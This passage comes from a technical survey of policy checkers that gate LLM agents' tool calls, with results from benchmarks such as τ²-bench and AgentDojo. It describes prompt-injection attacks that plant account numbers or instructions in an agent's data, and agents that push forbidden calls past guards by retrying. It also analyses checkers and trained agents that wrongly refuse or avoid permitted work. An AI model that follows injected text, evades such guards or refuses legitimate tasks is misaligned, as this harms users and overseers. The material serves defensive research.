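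This exposed a serious mistake in the telecom domain. The policy tells the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every static check but refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the recorded conversations.

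The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. It refused none of that tool's 44 calls in successful runs, and it makes sense to require a customer to pay before getting the line back. The developer should therefore remove the condition from the payment tool and keep it on the restoration tool.

Replay needs no new tests or language model, and its verdicts on the recorded history are exact because NOMOS is deterministic. No rule in the airline or retail domains reached the 90% threshold. The highest refusal rate was for airline bookings, where the gate would have refused five of six calls. Most refusals in these domains occurred because the agent made several changes after a single "yes" from the customer, while the gate requires a new confirmation for each.

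#### What replay can't show

A high threshold finds rules that are almost always wrong but misses those that are only sometimes wrong, such as the rule on basic economy tickets. Yu and colleagues found that mistake by having a stronger language model review 109 refusals from successful runs. The model labeled 57 of the refused calls permissible. Of these, 48 depended on whether one "yes" can cover several changes. The transcripts showed that the gate was right to refuse six of the other nine and wrong to refuse three, all cabin upgrades. A developer who uses this method can therefore expect many false alarms, but a person can read through a hundred or so refusals.

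Replay has several other limits:

- Successful runs can reveal wrong refusals, but not missing rules. If the model never extracted the rule on insurance, there is nothing to refuse the call.
- A successful run can contain a violation. In these benchmarks, the score depends largely on the final state of the database, so an agent can change a booking without asking for confirmation and still succeed.
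- After a refusal, a live agent would try something else, but the recording continues as if nothing had happened. The refusal rates therefore don't predict how often customers would fail to get what they want.
- The recordings may not include every tool. No successful airline run used the tool that issues travel certificates, so replay provided no evidence about the rule that guards it.

Outside a benchmark, an operator also has no automatic score to identify successful runs. Conversations handled by experienced staff might be a reasonable substitute for those runs, if the staff followed the policy.

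A checker's refusals are a good sign only if the policy forbids the refused calls. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate a hospital policy into Cedar, an access control language from Amazon. Their system includes static checks for rules that conflict or have no effect. They then applied the rules to recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with medical records. The rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

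Mondl and colleagues treat a higher rate as better because they wanted to measure how much of the policy the rules cover. But most of these runs came from ordinary tasks, not attacks, and a checker that blocked every change would have scored 100%. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own, so its tasks may not give the agent a chance to take these steps. Without a count of the legitimate changes that the rules blocked, the result doesn't show whether the checker is thorough or blocks too much to be usable.

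### Proving that the code meets a specification

Tests and replay cover only some possible inputs. A program verifier can prove that a function behaves correctly for every input, as long as someone has defined correct behavior in a formal language.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply this to generated policy code. A language model writes a Python function for the policy, along with a list of logical statements that the function should satisfy. The system looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then tests the function and uses Nagini, a verifier for Python, to check it against a contract. The contract has two parts:

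- A precondition states what must be true when the function starts.
- A postcondition states what must be true when it finishes.

Computer scientists write this as {precondition} program {postcondition}, a notation known as a Hoare triple.

Consider a simplified cancellation rule. A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking or with insurance, but never after flying part of the trip. A model might write:

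```python
def may_cancel(hours: int, insured: bool, flown: bool) -> bool:
    Requires(hours >= 0)
    Ensures(Implies(flown, not Result()))
    return hours <= 24 or insured and not flown
```

`Requires` states the precondition that the number of hours since booking isn't negative. `Ensures` states the postcondition that the result must be false if the customer has flown part of the trip.

The code contains a mistake because Python gives `and` higher precedence than `or`, so the ban on flown trips applies only to the insurance option. If a customer booked three hours ago and has already flown, the function returns true. A test suite might not include this case, but the verifier reports an error because it can't prove the postcondition. The model can then correct the last line to `(hours <= 24 or insured) and not flown`, and the proof succeeds for every possible number of hours.

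#### A proof is only as good as the contract

The contract above would also accept a function that always returns false, which would block every cancellation, including those the policy allows. To rule this out, the contract needs a second postcondition that requires a true result when the customer booked within 24 hours and hasn't flown. VeriGuard's prompt asks for statements about both allowed and denied cases, but nothing guarantees that the model covers all of them.

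The model that writes the contract can also misread the policy in the same way as the model that writes the code. After the first round, its input even includes the previous version of the code. When a proof fails, the system may revise either the code or the contract, so a weaker contract could make the proof succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users have to check the contract against their own intent.

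A safer design has someone approve the specification first and then keeps it fixed. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies written in Cedar. It splits the requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer, either a person or a language model, approves each one. From these conditions, a program calculates "floors", the requests that the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and a verifier checks it against both. A policy that refuses everything would fail because it doesn't allow the requests in the floors.

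In 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 89% of cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. But the reviewer can still approve a mistake. In one of Vatsa and colleagues' examples, band members may download tracks from their band's album. If the reviewer approves a data format that records only whether someone has the role "band member", members of any band can download the album. No later check can detect this, because every check uses the same data format.

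#### VeriGuard's results

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, in which attackers try to make agents misuse their tools. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate from 51.9% to 0% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 42.1% to 63.3%, compared with no defense.

These results provide little evidence about the value of the proofs. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. VeriGuard's advantage may come largely from how it responds after detecting a violation. In the main experiment, it stopped the offending tool call and asked the agent for a new plan. When it only blocked the action, the agent completed 38.1% of its tasks, slightly fewer than with the direct judge. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time,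 the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification.

VeriGuard's evaluation also included the hospital and web browsing tests that Xiang and colleagues had used for GuardAgent. VeriGuard made no mistakes in the hospital test. In the web test it caught 99% or 100% of the violations, depending on the model, while GuardAgent had caught 80%. But GuardAgent had refused none of the 100 legitimate requests, and VeriGuard's precision of 91% to 95% implies that it refused roughly 5 to 10 of them. Formal verification didn't prevent these errors, which could come from a wrong contract or from wrong inputs to a correct function.

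#### When a model fills in the arguments

The policy function can receive wrong inputs because VeriGuard doesn't require the agent's data to be structured. Each time the agent acts, a language model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's instructions and output and any other available text. For the cancellation rule, the model would have to infer `hours`, `insured` and `flown`.

The proof doesn't cover this step. If the model overlooks a flown segment and sets `flown` to false, the function correctly returns true for the arguments it received, and the customer gets a cancellation that the policy forbids. An attacker could also write the text and claim that the customer has insurance.

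An example in one of VeriGuard's prompts illustrates the risk. The text is a request for the agent to email "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson", and the model is supposed to return two addresses, including "dona@example.com", which doesn't appear in the text. A rule against emailing people outside the company would then check the model's guess, while the agent might send the message to a different address.

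Miculicich and colleagues use a model to extract the checker's arguments because they consider code less flexible. A model may be necessary when an agent's actions are free-form text. But a booking agent already calls its tools with structured arguments, and the database records when the customer booked and which flights have departed. An ordinary program can pass these values directly to the checker, so it receives the facts that the proof assumes.

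## Running the checkers inside the agent's loop

Once the checkers are tested, they need a program that runs them on each proposed action, passes their messages to the agent, and handles cases where the agent keeps proposing actions they reject.

### The check-and-retry loop

Zhou and colleagues publish the loop that WALL-E 2.0 uses in Mars and ALFWorld. The agent proposes one action, the world model predicts whether it will succeed, and the code rules can override the prediction. After a rejection, the agent reads the message and proposes again. In Python, the loop looks roughly like this:

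```python
def choose_action(state, graph, agent, world_model, rules, limit):
    message = ""
    for attempt in range(limit):
        action = agent(state, message)
        accepted, message = world_model(state, action)
        rejections = []
        for rule in rules:
            feedback, success, suggestion = rule(state, action, graph)
            if not success:
                rejections.append(f"{feedback} {suggestion}")
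        if rejections:
            accepted, message = False, " ".join(rejections)
        if accepted:
            return action
    return action
```

Suppose the agent has three pieces of wood and no table, and that a table and a wood pickaxe cost two pieces each:

1. The agent proposes to make a pickaxe. The world model predicts success, but the table rule rejects the action and advises the agent to move closer to a table.
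2. The agent proposes to place a table instead. No rule rejects this, so the environment carries it out.
3. On the next turn, the agent proposes the pickaxe again. It now has a table but only one piece of wood, so the rule about materials rejects the action.

The loop checks only one step ahead, so the agent got no warning that making the table would use up its wood. Checkers can reject an impossible action, but the agent still has to plan its later steps.

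The rules can override the world model only when it predicts success, so it can still block a good action by wrongly predicting failure. A developer with reliable rules could leave the world model out, as AutoHarness does, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

In the published algorithm, each new message replaces the previous one, so an agent could alternate between two rejected actions until it reaches the limit. Listing all the rejected actions in the message might prevent this, but small models sometimes repeat a failed action more often when they can see a record of it.

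### When the retries run out

The last line of the loop returns the agent's final proposal even if the rules rejected it. In a game like Mars, this usually wastes only a step. If the rule was wrong, the action succeeds, and WALL-E can use that result as evidence to discard the rule.

The same line would be dangerous with a permissive tool, because an agent could make a forbidden cancellation by proposing it until the retries ran out. For policy constraints, the last line should be `return None`, and the surrounding program should have the agent explain the refusal to the customer or transfer the conversation to a person.

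Customer-service systems often handle rejections within the conversation instead of in a separate retry loop. NOMOS and LEANGUARD return a rejection as the result of the tool call, so the agent can look up a record or ask the customer a question before trying again. This suits policies better because the agent often has to take some other action to meet a missing condition.

These systems still need a limit on how long an agent can keep trying. In *LEANGUARD*'s tests, a conversation could run for 240 steps or two hours. Without useful feedback, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions. A live service could reasonably involve a person after rejecting the same call two or three times.

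### Combining several verdicts

The loop above accepts any action that no checker rejects, so it allows every call to a tool that has no checker. In a booking system, for example, the agent could freely call a newly added refund tool until someone wrote a checker for it.

*LEANGUARD* closes this gap by requiring explicit permission. Its policies contain permits, requirements and prohibitions, which combine as follows:

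allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no check produces an error)

A tool without a permit is unavailable by default, and a broad permit can't override an unmet requirement. In the telecom domain, agents often tried to operate the customer's phone with tools that belong to the customer and have no permit. These attempts caused 534 of the 1,613 policy denials across all three domains.

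How a developer divides the rules also affects the messages the agent gets. The published crafting function stops at its first failed test, so an agent that lacks both a table and wood would learn about each problem in a separate attempt. With separate rules for the table and the materials, the loop above reports both problems at once.

### Handling crashes and missing facts

A small wrapper can apply the developer's choice between failing open and failing closed to every rule:

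```python
def run_rule(rule, state, action, graph, fail_open):
    try:
        return rule(state, action, graph)
    except Exception as error:
        log(rule, action, error)
        return "The check could not run.", fail_open, "Do not retry this action."
```

The message tells the agent not to retry because changing its proposal can't fix a crash. The log matters most if the system fails open, as Reddy and colleagues' hand-written gates do, because without it nobody would notice that a rule had stopped working.

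The wrapper catches a missing fact only if it raises an error. Suppose a rule allows a cancellation if `not state.get("flown")` is true. If the record has no "flown" field, `state.get("flown")` returns `None`, `not None` is true, and the rule allows the cancellation. Writing `state["flown"]` instead would raise an error that the wrapper can handle. The policy language in *LEANGUARD* treats a missing fact as an error, so a "not" or an "or" can't turn it into permission.

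A checker that fails closed can block calls for reasons unrelated to the policy, even when its rules are right. *LEANGUARD* stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of a technical fault involving the precision of prices.

*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course, describing an agent whose checks can return true, false or unknown. In one test, the agent must find and repair hidden faults in a simulated factory. A missing reading doesn't block an action by itself, but the feedback lists it as unresolved so the agent can take the reading. Actions that need an explanation to justify them, such as certain repairs, also require a hypothesis that current readings confirm, while inspections don't. Other systems could follow the same principle by allowing lookups but blocking changes when a check can't reach a verdict.

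### Which facts a checker may trust

NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims. But tool results can contain text that someone else wrote, such as an email or a bill, and an attacker can put false statements in that text.

For a banking agent, Yu and colleagues use a gate that allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's transaction history. It therefore rejects payments to an account number that appears only in a document. Attackers who hid instructions in the agent's data succeeded in 46.5% of 288 attempts without the gate and in none with it.

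The strict rule also blocks some legitimate work. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and only the file contains the account number, the gate refuses the payment. The gate can't distinguish this from an attack that plants an account number in a file. The agent could show the number to the user and ask for confirmation, but the benchmark gives it only a single instruction.

Trusted records can also be too weak as evidence. In 8 of the 288 attempts, the injected text led the agent to send money to someone already in the transaction history, and the gate allowed it, although a past payment doesn't show that the user wants to pay that person now.

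### What one confirmation covers

Many policies require the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it. Suppose an airline agent offers to move a flight and add two bags, and the customer answers "yes". The program has to decide whether that answer covers both changes or only the first.

NOMOS follows the strict reading. A change uses up its confirmation even if it fails, so the agent has to ask the customer again before retrying. Yu and colleagues argue that a retry is a new decision, and that an agent retrying on its own could drift from what the customer approved.

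The choice of reading strongly affects whether the gate appears to help. The measure is the share of retail conversations in which the agent completed the task without breaking any encoded rule. Under the strict reading, the gate raised this share from 41.0% to 47.8%. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the share was already 47.1% without the gate, and the improvement almost disappears.

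*LEANGUARD* ties each confirmation to an exact call, including its arguments, the details shown to the customer and the state of the record at the time. The agent can't get approval for one exchange and then carry out another. This suggests a compromise for the airline customer, in which the program would list both changes, store both exact calls after the "yes", and let the agent make each call once. The customer would answer one question, and the agent couldn't add a third change or alter the price.

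The program should mark a confirmation as used only after every checker has accepted the call, just before the tool runs. If the confirmation checker marked it, another checker could still reject the call, and the customer's approval would be used up without the tool running.

A refund request that times out may still have gone through. To prevent a second refund, *LEANGUARD* records each accepted call before it runs and keeps a single-use operation unavailable until the outcome is known.

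None of this ensures that the stored confirmation is accurate. In these experiments, a separate language model simulated the confirmation screen, and it made mistakes. In one case, the recorded approval left out a limit that the customer had placed on the payment.

The system also needs a way to grant permission. The second benchmark in *LEANGUARD*, DTap, tests whether attackers can make agents misuse their tools. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Task completion fell mainly because the test setup issued no permissions or confirmations for changes, so agents could only read data. In the telecom part, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, agents completed about 75% of them with or without the guard.

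### Enforcing rules or putting them in the prompt

A developer could skip the loop and simply give the rules to the agent. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches in Mars, using the same measures of reward and score as in their pruning experiment:

| Rules in the agent's prompt | World model that checks actions | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 3.6 | 4.0% |
| No | Language model without rules | 3.8 | 4.1% |
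| Yes | None | 5.5 | 7.4% |
| No | Language model with rules | 6.7 | 15.3% |
| Yes | Language model with rules | 6.3 | 13.1% |

The second row separates the effect of the loop from the effect of the rules. A language model that checks actions using only its general knowledge adds almost nothing, which makes sense in a game designed to contradict that knowledge. The rules help in either place, but they help more when a program enforces them. Using them in both places did slightly worse than using them only in the world model, though rewards in Mars vary enough that this could be chance.

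Enforcement also gives the agent a second attempt within the same turn, which an agent that only reads the rules doesn't get. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between 5.5 and 6.7 comes from these extra attempts.

Zhou and colleagues describe the increase from 3.6 to 6.7 as a 46.3% improvement, which is the gain divided by the final reward. The gain is 86% of the starting reward. The paper's other percentages don't all use the same base, so the raw values are easier to compare.

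### WALL-E's results and newer tests

The Mars experiments used GPT-4, and each method that learns from experience had five episodes of practice. These are the average results in the seven modified worlds:

| Method | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which reasons in text before each action | 4.6 | 5.2% |
| IfR, which learns rules and puts them in the prompt | 5.5 | 7.4% |
| WALL-E, 2024 version | 5.1 | 8.3% |
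| WALL-E 2.0 | 6.7 | 15.3% |
| DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system | 7.9 | 10.3% |

DreamerV3 earned the highest reward, but it trained for a million steps, compared with 5,600 for WALL-E 2.0.

IfR is the most relevant comparison because it also learns rules but lets the agent ignore them. WALL-E 2.0 did better in four of the seven worlds and worse in the other three, each of which combined two kinds of change. About three-quarters of its total lead came from one world, where only the survival settings had changed. WALL-E 2.0's reward there was 13.8, versus 7.7 for IfR, but it varied a lot between trials because the world's cows shoot arrows and sometimes surround the agent at the start.

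WALL-E 2.0 achieved its 98% success rate in ALFWorld with GPT-3.5-Instruct. ReAct completed 74% of the tasks, and the best earlier methods reached 95%, which left little room for improvement.

Newer tests are less favorable to WALL-E. Lee and colleagues ran both methods in Mars with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, with its reasoning turned off. WALL-E's reward averaged about 4.7 over all eight worlds, including the unmodified one, and IfR's averaged about 6.1. The original averages over the same worlds were 7.0 for WALL-E 2.0 and 5.9 for IfR. The difference was larger in the factory test, where the agent with WALL-E repaired 36% of the faults in medium-sized factories, compared with 67% for IfR.

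This isn't an exact replication, because Lee and colleagues used their own implementations and had the methods learn from a shared set of records instead of each building up its own through repeated play. Still, the results suggest that enforcing learned rules isn't always better than describing them to the agent, since a capable model can ignore bad advice but can't take an action that a bad checker blocks.

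NeSyC, another method in the same tests, also checks actions against learned conditions. In Mars, these conditions were often so restrictive that the agent kept waiting. In the factory test, NeSyC repaired no faults and recorded no failed repairs.

Checking actions can still work well with newer models. Lee and colleagues' own system checks actions, and it had the highest average reward in the modified Mars worlds and repaired 83% of the faults in medium-sized factories. One difference is that its rules describe types of object and their relationships, not individual objects. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *RoleWorld* that rules about specific objects can fail in a new world where a familiar object behaves differently. Their system therefore learns general roles and then works out which objects fill them.

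### What a rejection message should contain

*LEANGUARD* reports an experiment on the value of feedback. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench under three conditions. In the first, the models had no guard. In the second, a guard blocked forbidden calls and reported only that the call had not run. In the third, the guard also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

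| | No guard | Guard, no feedback | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations flagged for a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions later carried out correctly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The guard without feedback reduced task completion by 3.8 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance. The guard with feedback reduced it by 1.8 points, which could be chance. The difference between the two guards could also be chance, so the experiment is only weak evidence that feedback helps agents complete more tasks.

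There is better evidence that feedback changes what agents do after a rejection. Agents given feedback repeated the identical call after 22% of denials, compared with 30% for agents without it, and they more often met the missing requirement and then succeeded. Even so, they recovered only about one in eleven blocked actions.

The flags are only a rough measure of violations because they come from a language model that read the conversations and sometimes overlooked facts available to the guard. When the researchers replayed the unguarded conversations through the guard's rules, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed something. The guard blocks all such calls by design.

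The reasons for the 1,613 policy denials show why one standard message isn't enough:

| What the agent should have done | Denials |
|---|---|
| Used one of its own tools, not the customer's | 534 |
| Completed an earlier step, such as authentication | 298 |
| Changed the arguments of the call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Asked for the customer's approval | 185 |
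| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In about a fifth of these cases, any retry would have been wrong. A message like "Cancellation failed" encourages the agent to try again. It would be more useful to tell the agent that the ticket is basic economy, that the customer booked it 31 hours ago, and that it should explain the refusal instead of retrying.

A program can sometimes work out the correction. The researchers searched for small changes that would make a blocked call acceptable, and found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong arguments. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The search took a median of two milliseconds, but it ran after the conversations had ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would have used the suggestions.

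Detailed feedback is also risky when a rule depends on information the agent supplies. For example, if a cancellation needs an acceptable reason and the rejection message lists the acceptable ones, the agent can easily pick one the customer never gave. The message should instead tell the agent to ask the customer.

### Using verdicts to train the agent

A checker in the loop stops the agent's mistakes but doesn't make the agent less likely to repeat them in the next conversation. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used the NOMOS gate's verdicts to train the agent.

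The agent was Qwen3-8B, working on banking, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo, with and without malicious instructions hidden in its data. It attempted each training task several times, and a program replayed the gate over the recorded runs. In principle, this gives every run a reward:

r = u − λv

Here u is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, v is the number of calls the gate would have blocked, and λ sets the penalty for each. Yu used u and v to sort the runs rather than maximizing this reward directly. Completed runs without violations became good examples, and runs with a violation became bad examples, cut off just after the forbidden call to focus the training on it. The model first trained on the good examples alone, then on pairs of good and bad examples for the same task.

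The table shows results on tasks that Yu held out from training. All of these runs contained an attack, and the gate was off.

| Training | Runs with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Good examples only | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Pairs, bad examples without violations | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Pairs, bad examples from any failed run | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
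| Pairs, bad examples chosen by the gate | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Training on successful runs without the gate gave 30.8%, so the gate's verdicts added little as a filter for good examples. They were much more useful for choosing bad ones. The comparison with violation-free failures is good evidence that the improvement came from the policy information and not just from training on pairs.

The effect also carried over to some new situations. When the agent was trained only on banking and travel, its violations in office tasks fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. With the gate switched back on, the fully trained agent needed it in 8.8% of runs, compared with 39.2% before training. Yu recommends keeping the gate because the agent still attempts some forbidden calls.

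Part of the improvement came from the trained agent avoiding tools. It made 2.2 permitted payments per 100 runs, down from 24.4, and stopped creating calendar events in travel tasks. Its completion rate on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%.

The same problem was worse in the τ²-bench airline domain, where the labels came from hand-written rules. After training on pairs, the agent changed no bookings in 60 conversations. It therefore committed no violations, yet it still passed 31.7% of the trials, presumably because the right outcome in those was to change nothing. A developer who tracked only violations and overall success could miss that the agent had stopped changing bookings.

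Training can also reinforce a checker's mistakes. Of the 71 successful training runs that the gate marked as violating, 26 contained a change that the user had requested and the gate wrongly refused. The filter excluded these runs from the good examples, so the agent never learned from them that such changes were acceptable. Yu advises developers to replay the gate over the untrained agent's runs before training and look for refusals of requested changes. Editing the rule corrects a wrong refusal in the loop, but an agent that has already learned from it would need retraining.

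## Measuring missed violations and wrong refusals

Before relying on a checker, a developer needs to know how often it misses violations and how often it refuses legitimate actions. Measuring either requires a set of actions whose correct verdicts are already known. Many published figures depend heavily on where those verdicts came from.

### Recall, precision and the wrong-refusal rate

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and a person who knows the rules labels each one. The labels and the checker's verdicts might compare like this:

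| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action breaks the constraint | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Action satisfies the constraint | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Three measures follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of violations that the checker rejects, or 80/100 = 80%. The other 20% are missed violations.
- Precision is the share of rejections that are correct, or 80/98 = 82%.
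- The wrong-refusal rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of legitimate actions that the checker rejects, or 18/900 = 2%.

Precision depends on the agent as well as the checker. If a better agent broke the constraint in only 10 of 1,000 actions, the same checker would reject about 8 violations and 20 legitimate actions, so its precision would fall to 29%. Recall and the wrong-refusal rate are therefore easier to carry over from one agent to another, though they can also change if the new agent makes different kinds of mistakes.

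High precision can also hide low recall. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested a filter that looks for visible signs of a data leak. Its precision was 96%, but its recall was only 40% because it reacted almost exclusively to those signs. Rules written by language models can have a milder form of the same problem. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for runtime rules, each with a triggering event, conditions and a response. Yu and colleagues report that model-generated rules in this language had 96% precision and 71% recall for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces.

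### How errors add up over a task

A wrong-refusal rate of 2% sounds low, but an agent may take dozens of actions to finish a task. If each legitimate action has a probability *p* of a wrong refusal, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in *n* actions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Wrong refusals per action | 10 actions | 30 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
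| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |

If a checker wrongly refuses 2% of actions, about 45% of 30-action tasks will have at least one wrong refusal. Keeping that share below 5% would require a rate of about 0.17%, or one action in 600. Running several checkers at once raises the rate. Ten checkers that each wrongly refuse 0.2% of actions would together wrongly refuse about 2%, if their errors didn't overlap.

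In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a deterministic checker that wrongly refuses one cabin upgrade will probably refuse the next one too. As a result, fewer tasks are affected than the formula predicts, but retrying doesn't help the affected customers.

*AgentPolicyForge* trains a language model as a guard and tests it on VIOLA, a collection of recorded runs that average about 15 calls each. The guard blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 runs that contained no violation. If errors were independent, a wrong-refusal rate of only about 7% per call would produce this result. Eighteen runs are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer who looked only at the per-call rate could easily underestimate how many violation-free runs the guard disrupts.

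An agent can still complete a task after one of its calls is refused. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, which checks tool calls against formal rules. In τ²-bench, the agent completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline conversations where FORGE refused at least one call, and in 108 of 131 such retail conversations. These figures don't separate correct refusals from wrong ones, though the agent can often fix the problem after a correct refusal, for example by asking for confirmation, and may have nothing to fix after a wrong one.

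Some systems limit this damage by letting an action through after repeated refusals. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which combines Python checks with a separate model's answers to questions about the conversation. If JevAct sends a proposed change back twice, it executes the agent's next proposal without checking it. A wrong refusal therefore causes at most two extra attempts, but an agent that keeps trying can also get a forbidden call through.

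### What "coverage" can mean

Researchers often report a checker's coverage, but they use the word for different quantities.

"Coverage" can mean the share of a policy's rules that someone has turned into code. Mondl and colleagues used a medical policy with 88 rules, of which earlier researchers had encoded 23 by hand. Their generated policies cover more of the 88. Mondl and colleagues also use "coverage" for the share of recorded runs that the rules block, which depends on what the agent tried to do. A run in which the agent only looks up records can't count as blocked, however complete the rules are.

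A coarser measure is the share of a document's sections that produced any rule. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the compiler proposed rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. A section counts even if most of its sentences have no rule.

#### WALL-E's cover rate

Zhou and colleagues measure something else again. They first have a language model without any learned rules predict whether recorded actions will succeed. They collect its wrong predictions and calculate what share of them the learned rules correct:

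cover rate = wrong predictions corrected by rules / all wrong predictions

Over five rounds of learning in Mars, this rate rose from 0% to 92.3%. This is good evidence that the rules fix most of the model's mistakes about the game, but it doesn't mean the rules contain 92.3% of the game's constraints.

Suppose a game has ten constraints, and the model already predicts the effects of eight correctly. Rules for the other two would give a cover rate of 100%. If a developer used those rules as standalone checkers for a weaker model, eight of the ten constraints would have no checker. A constraint that never came up in the recorded actions wouldn't affect the rate either.

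The cover rate also doesn't count wrong refusals. A function that rejected every action would correct every case where the model wrongly predicted success. WALL-E's separate filter would normally remove such a function, but a developer who reports a cover rate should still report the wrong-refusal rate too.

### A gap between two published rules

The published rules for ALFWorld show what a high score can hide. Heating requires the agent to stand at the microwave with the object in its hand. The tests in the published heating and cleaning functions reduce to this:

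```python
# heat: reject if
held == obj and position != tool

# clean: reject if
held != obj
```

Suppose the agent is at the microwave, holding a cup, and proposes to heat a potato that is still in the fridge. The first half of the heating test is false because the cup isn't the potato, so the function accepts the action. If the agent proposed to clean the same potato, the cleaning function would reject the action and report that the agent isn't holding the potato.

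The cleaning function has the opposite gap because it never checks where the agent is:

| Holding the object | At the right place | Heating rule | Cleaning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| Yes | No | Reject | Accept |
| No | Yes | Accept | Reject |
| No | No | Accept | Reject |

Cleaning probably requires the agent to be at the sink. If so, only the first row should pass, which means the heating rule misses two of the three kinds of mistake and the cleaning rule misses one.

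These gaps barely affected the agent. It completed 96% of the heating tasks and all of the cleaning and cooling tasks, even though the published list has no rule for cooling. The language model presumably picked up objects first without needing a rule, so it rarely made the mistakes that the rules would have missed. A developer can find such gaps by listing the conditions for each action and testing every combination, as in the table above, instead of relying on the agent's success rate.

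#### Actions that work some of the time

WALL-E's rules return only true or false, so they can't represent that an action works only some of the time. This also makes the error measures hard to interpret. Suppose an agent tries to gather resources at night ten times, with identical checker inputs each time, and succeeds three times. A rule against gathering at night would reject all seven failures, for a recall of 100%, but also all three successes, for a wrong-refusal rate of 100%. Without the rule, both figures would be 0%.

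No function that uses only the recorded state can separate the seven failures from the three successes. The developer could add more information to the state, such as whether a hostile creature is nearby. Alternatively, the function could return the action's observed success rate, 30%, and let the agent decide whether the resources are worth the risk.

### How often violations get past NOMOS

For policies, the most detailed measurements come from Yu and colleagues. They had an agent based on Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, attempt 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. They ran every attempt once without a gate and once with NOMOS, whose compiled rules had already passed its static checks. The main measure is the share of executed changes, such as bookings and refunds, that broke the policy:

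| Domain | Gate | Changes | Violations | Rate | Rate if one "yes" can cover several changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Off | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline | On | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail | Off | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail | On | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The gate greatly reduced violations in both domains, however strictly one reads the rule about customer confirmation. The exact airline figure is uncertain because it is based on three violations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 7.3%.

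The remaining violations have specific causes. All three airline violations involved charges for baggage. The 40 in retail break down as follows:

| Why the gate allowed the call | Violations |
|---|---|
| No rule on where refunds may go or on exchanging an item for itself | 21 |
| The confirmation rule didn't cover changes to a customer's stored address | 9 |
| A later change relied on a "yes" already used for one of those address changes | 4 |
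| No rule requiring the agent to look up the order first | 5 |
| The gate allowed a call that its rules reject on replay | 1 |

In all but one case, the gate applied its rules correctly, but a rule was missing or covered too few tools. A developer can add the missing rules, but could not tell from the gate's own logs that they were missing.

#### The independent reference rules

To find the violations, Yu and colleagues wrote separate reference rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, and ran them over the recorded conversations. They couldn't use the gate's own rules, because a gate would rarely allow a call that those rules reject. Measured with its own rules, the retail gate would have had one violation instead of 40.

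The reference rules can also be wrong, so the researchers audited them by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversations for a sample of 160 changes. The model judged each change without seeing the reference rules or their verdicts, once using the full policy and once using only the clauses that the reference rules cover.

The two agreed on only about half the calls in either pass, which is no better than chance. The researchers then compared the 77 disagreements on the covered clauses with the transcripts:

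| Source of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The language model got a fact wrong | 30 |
| The policy's confirmation clause is open to interpretation | 43 |
| The reference rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

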